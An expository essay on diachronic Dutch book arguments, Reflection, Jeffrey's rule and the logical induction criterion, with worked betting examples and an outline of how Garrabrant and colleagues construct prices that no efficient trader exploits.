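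Mahtani agrees that the Dutch book argument for Reflection fails but thinks this is the wrong test. The student's bets lose in every world only if we leave out worlds where the result he learned was false. He could come out 0.06 ahead in those worlds, so including them would also defeat the argument for conditionalization. In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, she argues that even with such worlds left out, the test counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence. She proposes instead to test the bets by varying what the words mean. If "my price will be 0.6" meant something false, the reasoner would again be 0.30 ahead. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, replies that people bet on a particular claim, so what a different claim would have paid is irrelevant.

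Rescorla also rejects the book because the bookie can carry out the plan only if he reliably finds out whether the later price is 0.6. Suppose it is 0.6 but he misreads it and never offers the third bet. If A is false, the reasoner keeps 0.40 from the first trade and 0.10 from the ticket, and the bookie loses 0.50. People often misjudge each other's confidence, and their own, so Rescorla denies that the reasoner's loss is sure.

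This is a good objection when the agent is a person, but it is much weaker against a reasoner that writes down its prices and trades at them, because the bookie only has to read the prices. Zollman and Dorst reach a related conclusion about agents who are unsure of their own probabilities. If everyone knows that such an agent reliably acts on her probabilities, her actions reveal them, and in two of the three betting set-ups they consider, her violations of Reflection are either self-correcting or exploitable by a bookie.

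So the Dutch book does find a real fault in a reasoner with public prices, but it doesn't show which of the two prices is wrong. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* defends the reflection principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats it as an ideal of consistency that someone in bad circumstances may have good reason to depart from. The person on the drug should keep doubting that she can fly, and the problem is what the drug will do to her.

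Briggs reports an example from Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock that is close to the case of a reasoner with limited time. Their "Rational Joe" sometimes misjudges his evidence but corrects every mistake he notices. He knows he may be too confident tomorrow, but thinks he is equally likely to be underconfident by the same amount. His expected later probability therefore equals his present one, which is the martingale property. A reasoner can be slow and make mistakes and still have this property, as long as it doesn't expect its mistakes to favor one direction on average. If it knows that an hour's thinking usually leaves its probability 0.2 too high, it should subtract 0.2 at the end of the hour.

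### Thinking without a list of possible discoveries

An experimenter can usually list the results she might get, but someone thinking about a conjecture often can't. She may find a proof or a counterexample, but she may also think of a definition she had never considered, or notice that the problem resembles another one. She can't assign a probability today to each thing she might think of, because to list them she would have to have thought of them already. Lewis's Dutch book requires such a list, so it doesn't directly apply to most thinking.

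Sometimes thinking does come with a list, though. A program that searches for a contradiction for a thousand steps will either find one or not. Demski's two-part reasoner, in which one program records the results of such searches and a second turns the record into prices, was an attempt to use this. He wanted to show that as the record grows, the reasoner must obey a rule known as conservation of expected evidence:

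P_S(A) = sum over i of w_i × P_{S_i}(A).

Here S is the present record, each S_i is one way the record might grow, and w_i is the weight the reasoner gives to S_i. If finding a contradiction would raise a price, searching longer without finding one must lower it, as in the example where an hour's search should have lowered the price to 0.375.

A diachronic Dutch book needs bets on how the record will grow, but the reasoner so far has prices only for mathematical sentences. Demski therefore supposes that its language includes sentences about the search program, such as "a thousand-step search finds a contradiction in 'not A'". If G is one of these sentences, it is also a sentence of arithmetic, so the reasoner already has prices for G and for "A and G". Lewis's argument then applies, so when the record shows that G is true, the new price of A must be the old price of "A and G" divided by the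 old price of G.

This also constrains the prices before the search. If the search finds a contradiction in "not A" (call this event G), the price of A must go to 1. So before the search, the reasoner must price "A and G" the same as G, which means it already trusts the search program to be right.

The difficulty is who settles the bets on G. Demski had assumed that the bookie knows only what is on the record. To settle these bets, the bookie must also recognise that a certain sentence of arithmetic describes the search program, and conclude from the program's output that the sentence is true. The reasoner may not have made that connection, so the bookie has a small piece of inside information about logic, which the record was supposed to prevent. Demski admits that he has no justification for giving the bookie this power, except that the argument depends on it and the resulting requirement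 still looks possible to meet.

Even then, Demski can't derive the full rule. A reasoner that is ignorant of logic might not notice that "A and G" and "G and A" are the same claim, or that two ways for the record to grow exclude each other, in which case its prices needn't add up correctly. He proves a weaker version, which covers only lists of possible outcomes that the record already shows to be exclusive and complete for the claim. For those lists, the price of A is the sum of the reasoner's prices for A together with each outcome, and the rule follows by dividing and multiplying by the price of each outcome. Demski tried to construct a set of prices that meets all of his conditions at once, but he found this harder than he had hoped and did not show that one exists.

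The martingale property requires less. Zollman and Dorst treat whatever happens between the first and second set of bets as a black box that takes in the state of the world and outputs new probabilities. The reasoner doesn't need to list its possible discoveries, only its possible later prices, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Someone who has no idea what she will think of in the next hour can still ask whether she expects to be more confident at the end of it.

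### Changing prices without conditionalizing

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey questioned whether learning has to make anything certain in the first place. A mathematician might skim a proof of a lemma and come away 80% sure that it works, without being able to name any statement that she is now certain of. Suppose that a theorem is 0.9 likely if the lemma holds and 0.3 likely if it doesn't. When her probability for the lemma rises from 0.5 to 0.8, her probability for the theorem should go from 0.6 to

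0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78.

This is Jeffrey's rule. Brad Armendt constructed a Dutch book against anyone who plans to respond to such shifts in any other way. Like Lewis's Dutch book, it works only against someone who has such a plan.

The rule keeps the 0.9 and the 0.3 fixed, but thinking can change those too. An hour later the mathematician may realise that the lemma helps less than she thought and lower the 0.9 to 0.7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey did not treat keeping them fixed as a strict requirement. His wider position, radical probabilism, allows such changes, and Demski adopts it for logical uncertainty. On this view, conditionalization is one coherent way to change one's mind, suited to a reasoner that can list in advance what it might learn and will become certain of one item on the list. Lewis's bookie can't plan bets against a reasoner that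 has no such list, or no fixed rule for responding to it. That reasoner still has to make sure its prices don't drift in a direction it expects.

One objection is that you can turn any change in belief into conditionalization by adding a new statement to the list. The mathematician could add "skimming the proof moved me to 0.78" and conditionalize on that. Demski agrees that this is possible but points out that she must work out that 0.78 is right before she can say which statement she learned, so Bayes' theorem describes the change correctly without helping her make it.

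However, radical probabilism still allows useless or exploitable prices. A reasoner that prices every conjecture at 0.5 and refuses to think will never change a price, so no bookie can profit from a change. Its prices can satisfy the martingale property and still be useless. The property also concerns only the reasoner's own expectations. If a reasoner always raises "5 or higher" from 0.5 to 0.8 halfway through a computation, but each time sincerely expects the later price to average 0.5, van Fraassen's bookie cannot exploit the pattern because he plans his bets from the reasoner's stated prices. An opponent with a record of the last twenty digits can predict the rise, buy at 0.5 and sell at 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues' traders are opponents of this second kind, and they can keep betting for as long as the reasoner keeps thinking.

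## The logical induction criterion

An opponent who notices a pattern in a reasoner's past prices can bet on it without knowing why it holds. There are infinitely many possible patterns, and a reasoner that guards against one may still be exploited through another. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every opponent whose strategy a reasonably fast program could carry out. They call a sequence of prices a logical inductor if none of these opponents can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. To make this definition precise, they must specify what the reasoner publishes, how new theorems become known, which betting strategies count, and how much a bet is worth before it is settled.

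### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

A market here is a sequence of price lists, one for each day. P_n(A) is the price on day n of A, a sentence of arithmetic. Each price is a fraction from 0 to 1, and a single program must be able to compute every price on every day. Each day, the reasoner sets that day's prices and must then buy or sell any number of shares at those prices.

New theorems come from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner can read the database, but it is supposed to set prices that anticipate what will be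 added later.

A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if it treats "and", "or", "not" and "if" correctly. For example, "A or B" must be true exactly when A is true or B is true. A world is plausible on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence in D_n true.

Each row of the earlier table about the remainder of N describes one kind of world, which stops being plausible once the database contains a sentence that rules it out. This is close to Hacking's proposal, except that a public database, rather than the reasoner, rules out worlds.

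Like Garber's bookie, the definition assumes only propositional logic. It treats a sentence that begins "every number" as a single unit. Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) can therefore be true in a world where "100 is the sum of two primes" is false, until the database contains the implication from the first to the second.

### What a trader can do

A trading strategy for day n names finitely many sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy. A negative number means selling. The formula can use any price up to and including day n, and it can add, multiply, take the larger of two numbers, or divide by a number that is at least 1. One such formula is

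max(0, P_6(A) − P_7(B)).

If A cost 0.5 on day 6 and B costs 0.2 on day 7, the strategy buys 0.3 shares. If B costs more than A did, it buys none. All the permitted operations are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly.

Another strategy compares a sentence with its double negation. Suppose that on day 5 A costs 0.40 and "not not A" costs 0.50. The strategy buys 0.1 shares of A, a number equal to the price difference, and sells the same number of the more expensive sentence. It pays 0.04, receives 0.05, and keeps 0.01. The shares cancel out because both sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world. This strategy uses a single rule of logic and works without information about what A means.

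A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program only writes the strategy as a formula, and the day's prices go into it afterwards, so a trader can react to prices it would not have had time to compute.

A trader's program can also contain any finite list of facts, so some trader has 37 × 43 = 1591 built in from the first day, and another has the first million digits of pi.

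Traders are limited to polynomial time partly for convenience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, remark that this choice is "not crucial to the definition". A stricter limit would give the reasoner fewer patterns to learn and could make its prices quicker to compute.

### When a trader exploits the prices

A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings separately in each plausible world. They add up what the shares would be worth if that world were the real one, then subtract the trader's net spending.

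Suppose a trader buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" at 0.90, sells 3 shares of "1+1≠2" at 0.05, and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 0.98. It pays 3.60 and receives 1.13, so it has spent a net 2.47. The table gives the value of its holdings in each kind of world.

| | Goldbach true | Goldbach false |
|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 true | +0.53 | +1.53 |
| 1+1=2 false | −6.47 | −5.47 |

Before the database contains "1+1=2", the trader could be down by 6.47. Afterwards only the top row is plausible, and the trader is ahead whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

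Let T_1 + … + T_n stand for everything the trader has bought and sold up to day n, and let W(T_1 + … + T_n) be its value in world W. Now collect these values for every day and every world that is plausible on that day:

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the prices if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

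The first example in the paper is a reasoner that prices "1+1=2" at 0.5 every day. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose the proof enters the database on day 100. By the end of day 99, the trader has spent 49.50, and there are still plausible worlds in which its shares are worthless. On day 100, those worlds are ruled out. The trader's 100 shares, bought for 50, are now worth 100, and it gains another 0.50 every day after that. Its possible losses never exceeded 49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the prices.

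If nobody could ever settle the sentence, the same strategy would not count as exploitation, because the trader's possible losses would grow every day along with its possible gains.

A trader can exploit prices even if none of its shares ever pays out. In the paper's second example, Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but can neither prove nor disprove A or B alone. The trader buys 10 shares of A at 0.20 and 10 shares of B at 0.30, spending 5 in total. Until the database contains "A or B", there are plausible worlds in which both are false and the trader is down by 5. After that, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader is up by at least 5. If the prices stay where they are, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and its net gain will grow without limit.

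By this standard, the earlier opponent who bought an unsettled conjecture and its negation for a total of 0.70 is ahead by 0.30 immediately, since every plausible world makes one of the two true. The reasoner's prices are bad even if no one ever collects that profit. A definition that counted only profits already paid out would let the reasoner price undecidable sentences however it liked.

The trader's unlimited gain also only needs to be possible, not guaranteed. Suppose that the price of an undecidable sentence halves every day, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than 1 in total, and in the worlds where the sentence is true its net worth grows by almost 1 a day. This trader exploits the prices, even though it loses all the money it spent in the worlds where the sentence is false.

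### How the criterion differs from the rule against Dutch books

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the classical rule against Dutch books. One difference is that the bookie's role goes to a trader, which must be a program with a limited running time, whereas de Finetti put no limit on what the bookie knows or how long he can calculate. This limit alone would not protect a reasoner that prices "37 × 43 = 1591" at 0.9, since some traders have that equation built in and gain 0.1 on every share they buy.

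The reasoner is protected mainly because a trader must be able to gain without limit to exploit it, whereas a classical bookie needs only one sure gain of any size. Suppose the reasoner prices the equation at 0.9 for a thousand days and at 1 from then on. A trader can make money on each of those thousand days, but it can buy only so many shares in that time, so its total gain is finite and it does not exploit the prices. A reasoner that keeps making the same kind of mistake can be exploited. If it prices a new correct product at 0.9 every day, a trader that can do the multiplication will profit from it forever.

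The classical test applies to one list of prices, and a Dutch strategy uses prices from before and after a change. Under the logical induction criterion, a trader can combine prices from any number of days, so the criterion needs no separate rule about changing one's mind. It already rules out the predictable rise from 0.5 to 0.8 on every new digit of pi, which van Fraassen's bookie could not exploit. However, the criterion applies to the whole infinite sequence of prices, so nobody can tell from the first million days whether a reasoner satisfies it.

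### Why orders must vary continuously

No reasoner could satisfy the criterion without something like the rule that traders must respond continuously to prices. Let X be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 0.5. Arithmetic can express X by the same method that let the program Q look up the price of a claim about itself. If the reasoner prices X at 0.49, X is true and a share is worth 1, but if the price is 0.50, X is false and a share is worth 0.

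A trader that could switch abruptly would buy a share at any price below 0.5 and sell one at 0.5 or above. It would gain at least 0.5 whatever price the reasoner set. With a new sentence of this kind every day, it could exploit any prices.

A continuous trader cannot switch like this. If it buys a share at 0.49 and sells one at 0.50, there must be a price in between, perhaps 0.495, at which it does neither. The reasoner can choose that price, and the trader will not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of continuity as limited precision, as if the trader could see the prices but not detect very small differences between them.

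They also consider a logical inductor that prices a new sentence of this kind each day, one that is true if and only if its price that day is below 0.8. They prove that these prices approach 0.8, and come so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 the next price will fall on. If a price below 0.8 looked more than 80% likely, traders would buy and push the price up, and if it looked less likely than that, they would sell.

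The continuity requirement is a real concession to the reasoner. The reasoner's prices are fractions in a spreadsheet, and a human opponent could read them exactly and react as abruptly as she liked. But she would win at every possible price of X, so her success would not show that the reasoner had chosen a bad one. If at least one reasoner is to satisfy the criterion, it has to limit the opponent somehow, though not necessarily by continuity. Garrabrant and colleagues mention one alternative, which is to hide the prices and show traders only random verdicts of "true" or "false", drawn with probabilities equal to the prices.

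### Constructing prices that no efficient trader exploits

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm and prove that its prices satisfy the criterion for any deductive process. Even with the limit above, it isn't obvious that any reasoner can do this, because there are infinitely many traders and prices that defeat one may help another.

An early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues explains the idea with a finite number of traders. The reasoner gives each trader 1 dollar and stops it from betting more than it has. Each day, the reasoner looks for prices at which every share one trader buys is sold by another. Money then only moves between the traders, so none of them can ever have more than the total they all started with. Traders that spot real patterns grow rich and have more influence on later prices, while those that bet badly go broke.

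With infinitely many traders, the full algorithm first needs a way to set prices against a single trader whose strategy for the day it knows. Imagine adjusting a list of prices P by this rule:

new price of A = max(0, min(1, P(A) + number of shares of A the trader buys at P)).

The rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but keeps it between 0 and 1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but the algorithm only needs a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists, because the rule is continuous and turns any list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list. The rule is continuous because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices.

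At the unchanged prices, the trader either orders nothing on a given sentence, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0. A share is always worth between 0 and 1, so the trader gains nothing in any world. For example, if a trader's strategy is to buy 0.7 − P(A) shares of A, the algorithm sets the price at 0.7 and the trader does nothing. If a trader would buy a share at any price, the algorithm sets the price at 1.

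The exact solution may include irrational prices, so the algorithm searches through finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) on day n, whichever world is true. The trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

The single trader will eventually combine all the efficient ones. One member's unlimited losses could cancel out another's gains, so the algorithm gives each trader a budget b. If on some earlier day the trader would have been down by b or more in a world that was then plausible, it makes no more trades. Otherwise, the algorithm shrinks the day's order until the trader is down by no more than b in every plausible world. For instance, a trader with a budget of 1 that is down by 0.70 in some plausible world can lose only 0.30 more there. If today's order could lose it another 0.60 in that world, the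 algorithm carries out half of the order.

A large enough budget doesn't change the trades of a trader that exploits the prices. The trader that bought "1+1=2" for 0.50 a day was down by at most 49.50, so with a budget of 50 it trades as before. With a budget of 49, it runs out of money after day 98. It never trades again, even though its 98 shares are worth 98 when the proof arrives two days later.

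Budgeting is also the only step that uses the deductive process. When a proof removes the worlds in which a sentence is false, traders that bought the sentence get back the part of their budget that was at risk, and traders that sold it do not. The algorithm doesn't need to understand the theorems. The database might contain only the information that sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true, without indicating what either one means.

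To combine the traders, the algorithm needs a list that includes every efficient one. No program can decide in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy within that limit, the trader makes no trades that day.

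There is no way to know in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so the algorithm includes each trader once with every whole-number budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds them all up to form a single large trader called the trading firm. Trader k joins on day k, so the firm has finitely many traders on any given day. Each trader appears with infinitely many budgets, but those above a certain size have no effect on that day's orders, so the algorithm can handle them together.

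The most the firm can lose is the sum of its members' weighted budgets:

sum over k and b of b × 2^(−k−b) = 2.

Now suppose that trader k exploits the prices and that b is a large enough budget for it. Whatever the other members do, the firm's value is at least

2^(−k−b) × (trader k's value) − 2.

Trader k's value can grow without limit, so the firm's value can too. The firm therefore exploits any prices that an efficient trader exploits.

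Each day, the algorithm works out the firm's strategy from the past prices and then sets the new prices to limit the firm's gains. The firm's total gain stays below 1, so it does not exploit the prices. If any efficient trader exploited the prices, the firm would too, so no efficient trader does. The prices therefore form a logical inductor. The argument does not depend on which theorems the deductive process proves or how slowly it proves them, so the same algorithm works if the process proves theorems of set theory instead of arithmetic.

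### What the construction costs

The two limits on the firm also show how long a mistake might last. The firm's value is always below 1, so the value of trader k with budget b is always below 3 × 2^(k+b). Suppose the trader that buys "1+1=2" every day is number 10 on the list and has a budget of 50. Its value could reach about 3.5 × 10^18 before the proof rules out further gains. Gaining 0.50 a day, it would take about 7 × 10^18 days to get there.

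Other traders should correct the price much sooner. A trader that buys only after the proof is in the database risks nothing, so a budget of 1 is enough. If this trader is number 11 on the list, it can gain 0.50 a day for at most about 25,000 days. This guarantee is better, but it still allows a mistake about 1 + 1 to last a long time.

Each of those days may take an enormous amount of computing. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the possible prices, which they leave open. To test a single price list their way, the algorithm has to check the firm's gain for every combination of truth values of the sentences it is trading. With just 50 unrelated sentences, there are about 10^15 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and do not intend the algorithm for practical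 use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which describes an ideal method of learning from data, one that no computer can carry out.

A better algorithm might avoid some of this work, but no logical inductor for arithmetic can have prices that take only polynomial time to compute. If one did, a trader could run the pricing program in advance to learn whether the price of X would be below 0.5, then buy one share if it would be and sell one if not. The order doesn't take the market's prices as input, so it counts as continuous, and the trader wins at least 0.50. The trader could repeat this forever without ever risking more than 1 by waiting for the database to settle each bet before making the next. A reasoner can therefore be safe from all polynomial-time traders only if it uses more computing power than any of them.

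More computing per day might let prices settle in fewer days, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem. They prove that no program can take an arbitrary sentence and a margin, such as 0.01, and compute a day after which the price will always be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable.

This program would make it possible to determine whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof. The second tries smaller and smaller margins and looks for a day after the one the program gave when the price is still too low. If the sentence is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, and the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. One search would always finish with the right answer, which is impossible because no program can decide for every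 sentence of arithmetic whether it is provable.

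## What the criterion guarantees over time, and what it leaves open

The logical induction criterion is defined only in terms of traders and what they can win. It doesn't directly require prices to converge, to obey the probability axioms, or to match the reasoner's expectations of its later prices. Garrabrant and colleagues derive all of these properties from it, mostly by supposing that the prices lack a property and then describing an efficient trader that would exploit those prices.

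### Prices that settle

A logical inductor's price for every claim A must approach a limit, P_∞(A). Suppose the price never settled. It would then cross some band, say from 0.4 to 0.6, infinitely many times in each direction. A trader could buy one share when the price is below 0.4, wait until it is above 0.6, and sell, without having to predict when the swings will come. Each round trip would gain more than 0.20, and the trader would never risk more than the cost of one share. The trader needs the right band built in, but there are infinitely many traders, and some trader has it. Its profits would grow without limit while its risk stayed bounded, which the criterion rules out.

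The full proof has to deal with two complications. Traders can't switch abruptly between buying and selling, so this one phases its orders in. If it already holds h shares, it orders

(1 − h) × b − h × s

more. Here b rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 0.45 to 0.40, and s rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 0.55 to 0.60.

The other complication is the size of the orders. A trader that bought 10 shares in the first dip, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third might profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the prices. The formula prevents this by keeping h between 0 and 1. Since the trader buys only below 0.45 and sells only above 0.55, its cash is always at least

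−0.50 + 0.05 × (total number of shares traded).

The trader can never be down by more than 0.50. If the price keeps crossing the band, the number of shares traded and the trader's cash both grow forever.

The limiting prices also obey the ordinary probability axioms. In the earlier example, A is the claim that the number N leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, B is the claim that it leaves remainder 2, and C is the claim that 3 does not divide it. If their prices settled near 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a trader could make the earlier three trades every day and gain about 0.20 each time, once the database contained the facts that connect the claims. Similar traders could profit from a proved sentence whose price stays below 1, or a refuted one whose price stays above 0.

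Additivity holds in the limit even for conjectures that the axioms neither prove nor refute, because the criterion doesn't require bets to be settled. The limiting prices of such a conjecture and its negation still add up to 1.

However, good behavior in the limit is easy to achieve for theorems. A reasoner could price every sentence at 0 until it saw a proof and at 1 afterward. Its price for each theorem would eventually be right, but would be useless to anyone who wanted an opinion before the proof. An algorithm Demski published in 2012 already had prices that were fully coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of logical induction is how early its prices become reasonable.

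### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Let A_n be the claim that it outputs one of these numbers when given input n. Anyone can prove A_n by running the program, but this might take 10 days for A_2, 100 days for A_3, and so on. Writing the claim down is quick, however, and that is all the next result requires. If a polynomial-time program can generate a sequence of theorems A_1, A_2, A_3, ..., then

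P_n(A_n) → 1 as n → ∞.

By day n, the reasoner is nearly certain of the nth theorem, however long its proof will take.

A trader could wait for a day n when A_n costs less than 0.99, buy one share, and make no more trades until the database contains enough to prove A_n. It would then have gained at least 0.01 and could start again. If the price were below 0.99 on infinitely many of these days, the trader could repeat this forever while risking less than 1 at a time, which the criterion rules out. So after some day, the price of A_n on day n is always at least 0.99. The same argument works for any other threshold below 1.

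Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Matching the nth claim with the nth day is arbitrary. The even-numbered and odd-numbered claims each form an efficient sequence too, so the reasoner will eventually learn to recognize two new theorems a day, or n² of them by day n.

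The reasoner also learns how claims are related, even when it can't tell which are true. It might have no idea whether the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but its prices for the three claims on day n will add up to nearly 1. If exactly three of every seven claims are true, its prices for each group of seven will add up to nearly 3. The criterion requires much more than Hacking's rule did, because even the price of an unproved claim has to fit any pattern that an efficient trader could bet on.

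### Expecting no change on average

To state a version of the martingale property for logical inductors, we need to define the reasoner's expectation of a later price. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues use the average of n prices:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × sum over i from 0 to n − 1 of P_n("X > i/n").

Suppose that on day 10 the reasoner thinks a later price is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2. It prices "above 0" and "above 0.1" at 1, the next four claims at 0.5, and the last four at 0. The average of these ten prices is 0.4, the correct expectation. As n increases, the steps between the claims get smaller and the method becomes more accurate.

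Now let A_1, A_2, A_3, ... be any sequence of claims that a polynomial-time program can generate, and let f(n) be a day later than n, such as day 2n or day 2^n. The theorem called "no expected net update" is

P_n(A_n) ≈ E_n("P_f(n)(A_n)"),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to 0 as n grows. On day n, the reasoner's price for the nth claim is close to what it expects the price to be on day f(n).

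A trader could exploit a lasting gap by copying the bookie in Zollman and Dorst's heads-and-tails example. Suppose A_n keeps costing 0.50 on day n when the expected later price is 0.60. The trader buys a share in A_n for 0.50. It also sells 1/n of a share in each of the n claims about the later price, which brings in 0.60. On day f(n) it sells its share in A_n at the new price, which covers what it owes on the n claims to within 1/n. It keeps about 0.10 and can repeat the plan once the database has settled the bets. The trader has to recognize day f(n) when it arrives, so the theorem requires that f(n) be computable in time polynomial in f(n).

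A related theorem, self-trust, concerns what the reasoner would think if it learned its later price. Roughly,

E_n(A_n | P_f(n)(A_n) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to 0". A reasoner that currently thinks a claim unlikely will still give it a probability of at least about 0.95 on the supposition that it will later price the claim above 0.95.

The exact theorem replaces the supposition with a soft switch, S_n. This is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises steadily to 1 as the later price goes from p to slightly more than p, and stays at 1 after that. With 1(A_n) equal to 1 if A_n is true and 0 if it is false, self-trust is

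E_n(1(A_n) × S_n) ≳ p × E_n(S_n).

The soft switch matters for claims about the reasoner's own prices. Let A_n be true if and only if the reasoner's price for A_n on day f(n) is below 0.5. If the reasoner supposes that this later price will be exactly 0.5, it can conclude that A_n is false, so it should not trust the later price, and the theorem doesn't require it to. If it supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, it can't tell which side of 0.5 the price will fall on, and it gives A_n a probability of about 0.5.

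These two results are an asymptotic form of the martingale property and of van Fraassen's Reflection. For a particular claim and pair of days, today's price may be far from the expected later price. But for any sequence of claims that an efficient program can generate, the gap exceeds any fixed margin, such as 0.01, only finitely many times. The theorems give no date by which these failures must end.

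### Bad prices on any finite number of days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can change a logical inductor's prices in any way on a finite number of days, such as setting every sentence's price to 0 on day 23, and the result is still a logical inductor. The main reason is that a trader places only finite orders on the altered days, so the change affects its total gains by a fixed amount, which can't turn limited winnings into unlimited ones. A trader's later orders may depend on the altered prices, but if those prices fit in a finite table, another trader can have the table built in and place the same orders in the original market.

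The criterion puts no limit on what a reasoner can lose by a given date. On day 23, an opponent could get 1,000 shares of "1+1=2" for nothing and collect 1,000. The reasoner must sell as many shares as anyone asks for, so it can lose any amount in a single day. It could set the same prices every day for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion.

The criterion also allows the simplest kind of Dutch book on early days. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the reasoner has not learned how "and" works by day 17 and prices "A and B" at 0.12 but B at 0.01. These prices imply that the probability of A given B is 1,200%. An opponent can sell the reasoner "A and B" for 0.12, buy B from it for 0.01, and keep at least 0.11 in every case.

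Their algorithm does better than the criterion requires, because its limit on each trader's gains holds every day. If we ruined the prices on day 23, this limit could fail, but the criterion would still hold. Protection by a given date therefore depends on how the reasoner sets its prices and whether the limit is small enough to be useful.

### Opponents with more computing power

The guarantees also depend on which traders the reasoner has to withstand. For example, let A_n be the claim that the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is even, where Ack is the Ackermann function. These claims are quick to write down, but the function grows so fast that, as far as anyone knows, no polynomial-time program can work out the digits.

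Suppose that half of the claims are true, and that no efficient method can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the proportion is different, even by using the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of A_n on day n must then approach 0.5. A reasoner that kept its price at 0.6 would lose to a trader that sold shares and waited for the database to settle them. (If the reasoner had enough time to compute the digits itself, its prices would reveal the answers, and the assumption would not hold.)

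Suppose an opponent has a computer fast enough to find each digit before she bets, and the database adds the answer the next day. The definition of a deductive process allows this because it doesn't limit how long the database may take to compute its entries. The opponent buys a share if the digit is even and sells one if it is odd. The table shows four days, once the price is close enough to 0.5 that we can ignore the difference.

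| Digit | Her order | She pays or receives at first | Settlement the next day | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | buys 1 share | pays 0.50 | receives 1 | +0.50 |
| 7 | sells 1 share | receives 0.50 | pays 0 | +0.50 |
| 1 | sells 1 share | receives 0.50 | pays 0 | +0.50 |
| 8 | buys 1 share | pays 0.50 | receives 1 | +0.50 |

After a thousand such days she is ahead by 500, and she was never down by more than 0.50 in any plausible world. Her winnings meet the definition of exploitation. Her orders don't depend on the price, so the continuity rule doesn't exclude her. The only reason she doesn't count as a trader is that her calculations take too long.

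Like the bookie who had done a multiplication, she may have exposed a fault or merely used inside information. The criterion distinguishes the two by a limit on the opponent's running time. With a stricter limit, more opponents could take 0.50 a day from the reasoner.

Extending the criterion to traders that compute for longer would make the reasoner safer but require it to compute more. No program can be safe from every opponent that runs a program, because an opponent with enough time can run the reasoner's pricing program in advance. An efficient trader still counts as efficient on a machine a million times faster, because multiplying a polynomial by a million gives another polynomial. The criterion protects the reasoner against such a trader, but possibly only after enormous losses.

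Large losses alone don't show that an opponent exploited the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the claims in a group are either all true or all false, depending on a digit that is too hard to predict. The reasoner should price each claim at 0.5. The tenth group contains a billion claims, so an opponent who buys a share in each will win or lose half a billion. If she wins, the reasoner has a terrible record, because it gave a probability of 0.5 to a billion claims that were all true. But she hasn't exploited it, because she risked as much as she won.

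### Limits that hold by a given date

One way to get a useful limit on every date is to protect the reasoner against a short list of strategies. Take the version of the algorithm with finitely many traders, and suppose there are N of them, each able to lose at most 1. As in the full construction, the reasoner chooses prices at which their combined gain stays below 1. If one trader has gained G, the others have lost at most N − 1 between them, so

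G − (N − 1) < 1, and therefore G < N.

This holds on every day and in every plausible world. With 1,000 strategies on the list, none can average 0.10 a day over 10,000 days, or 0.001 a day over a million days.

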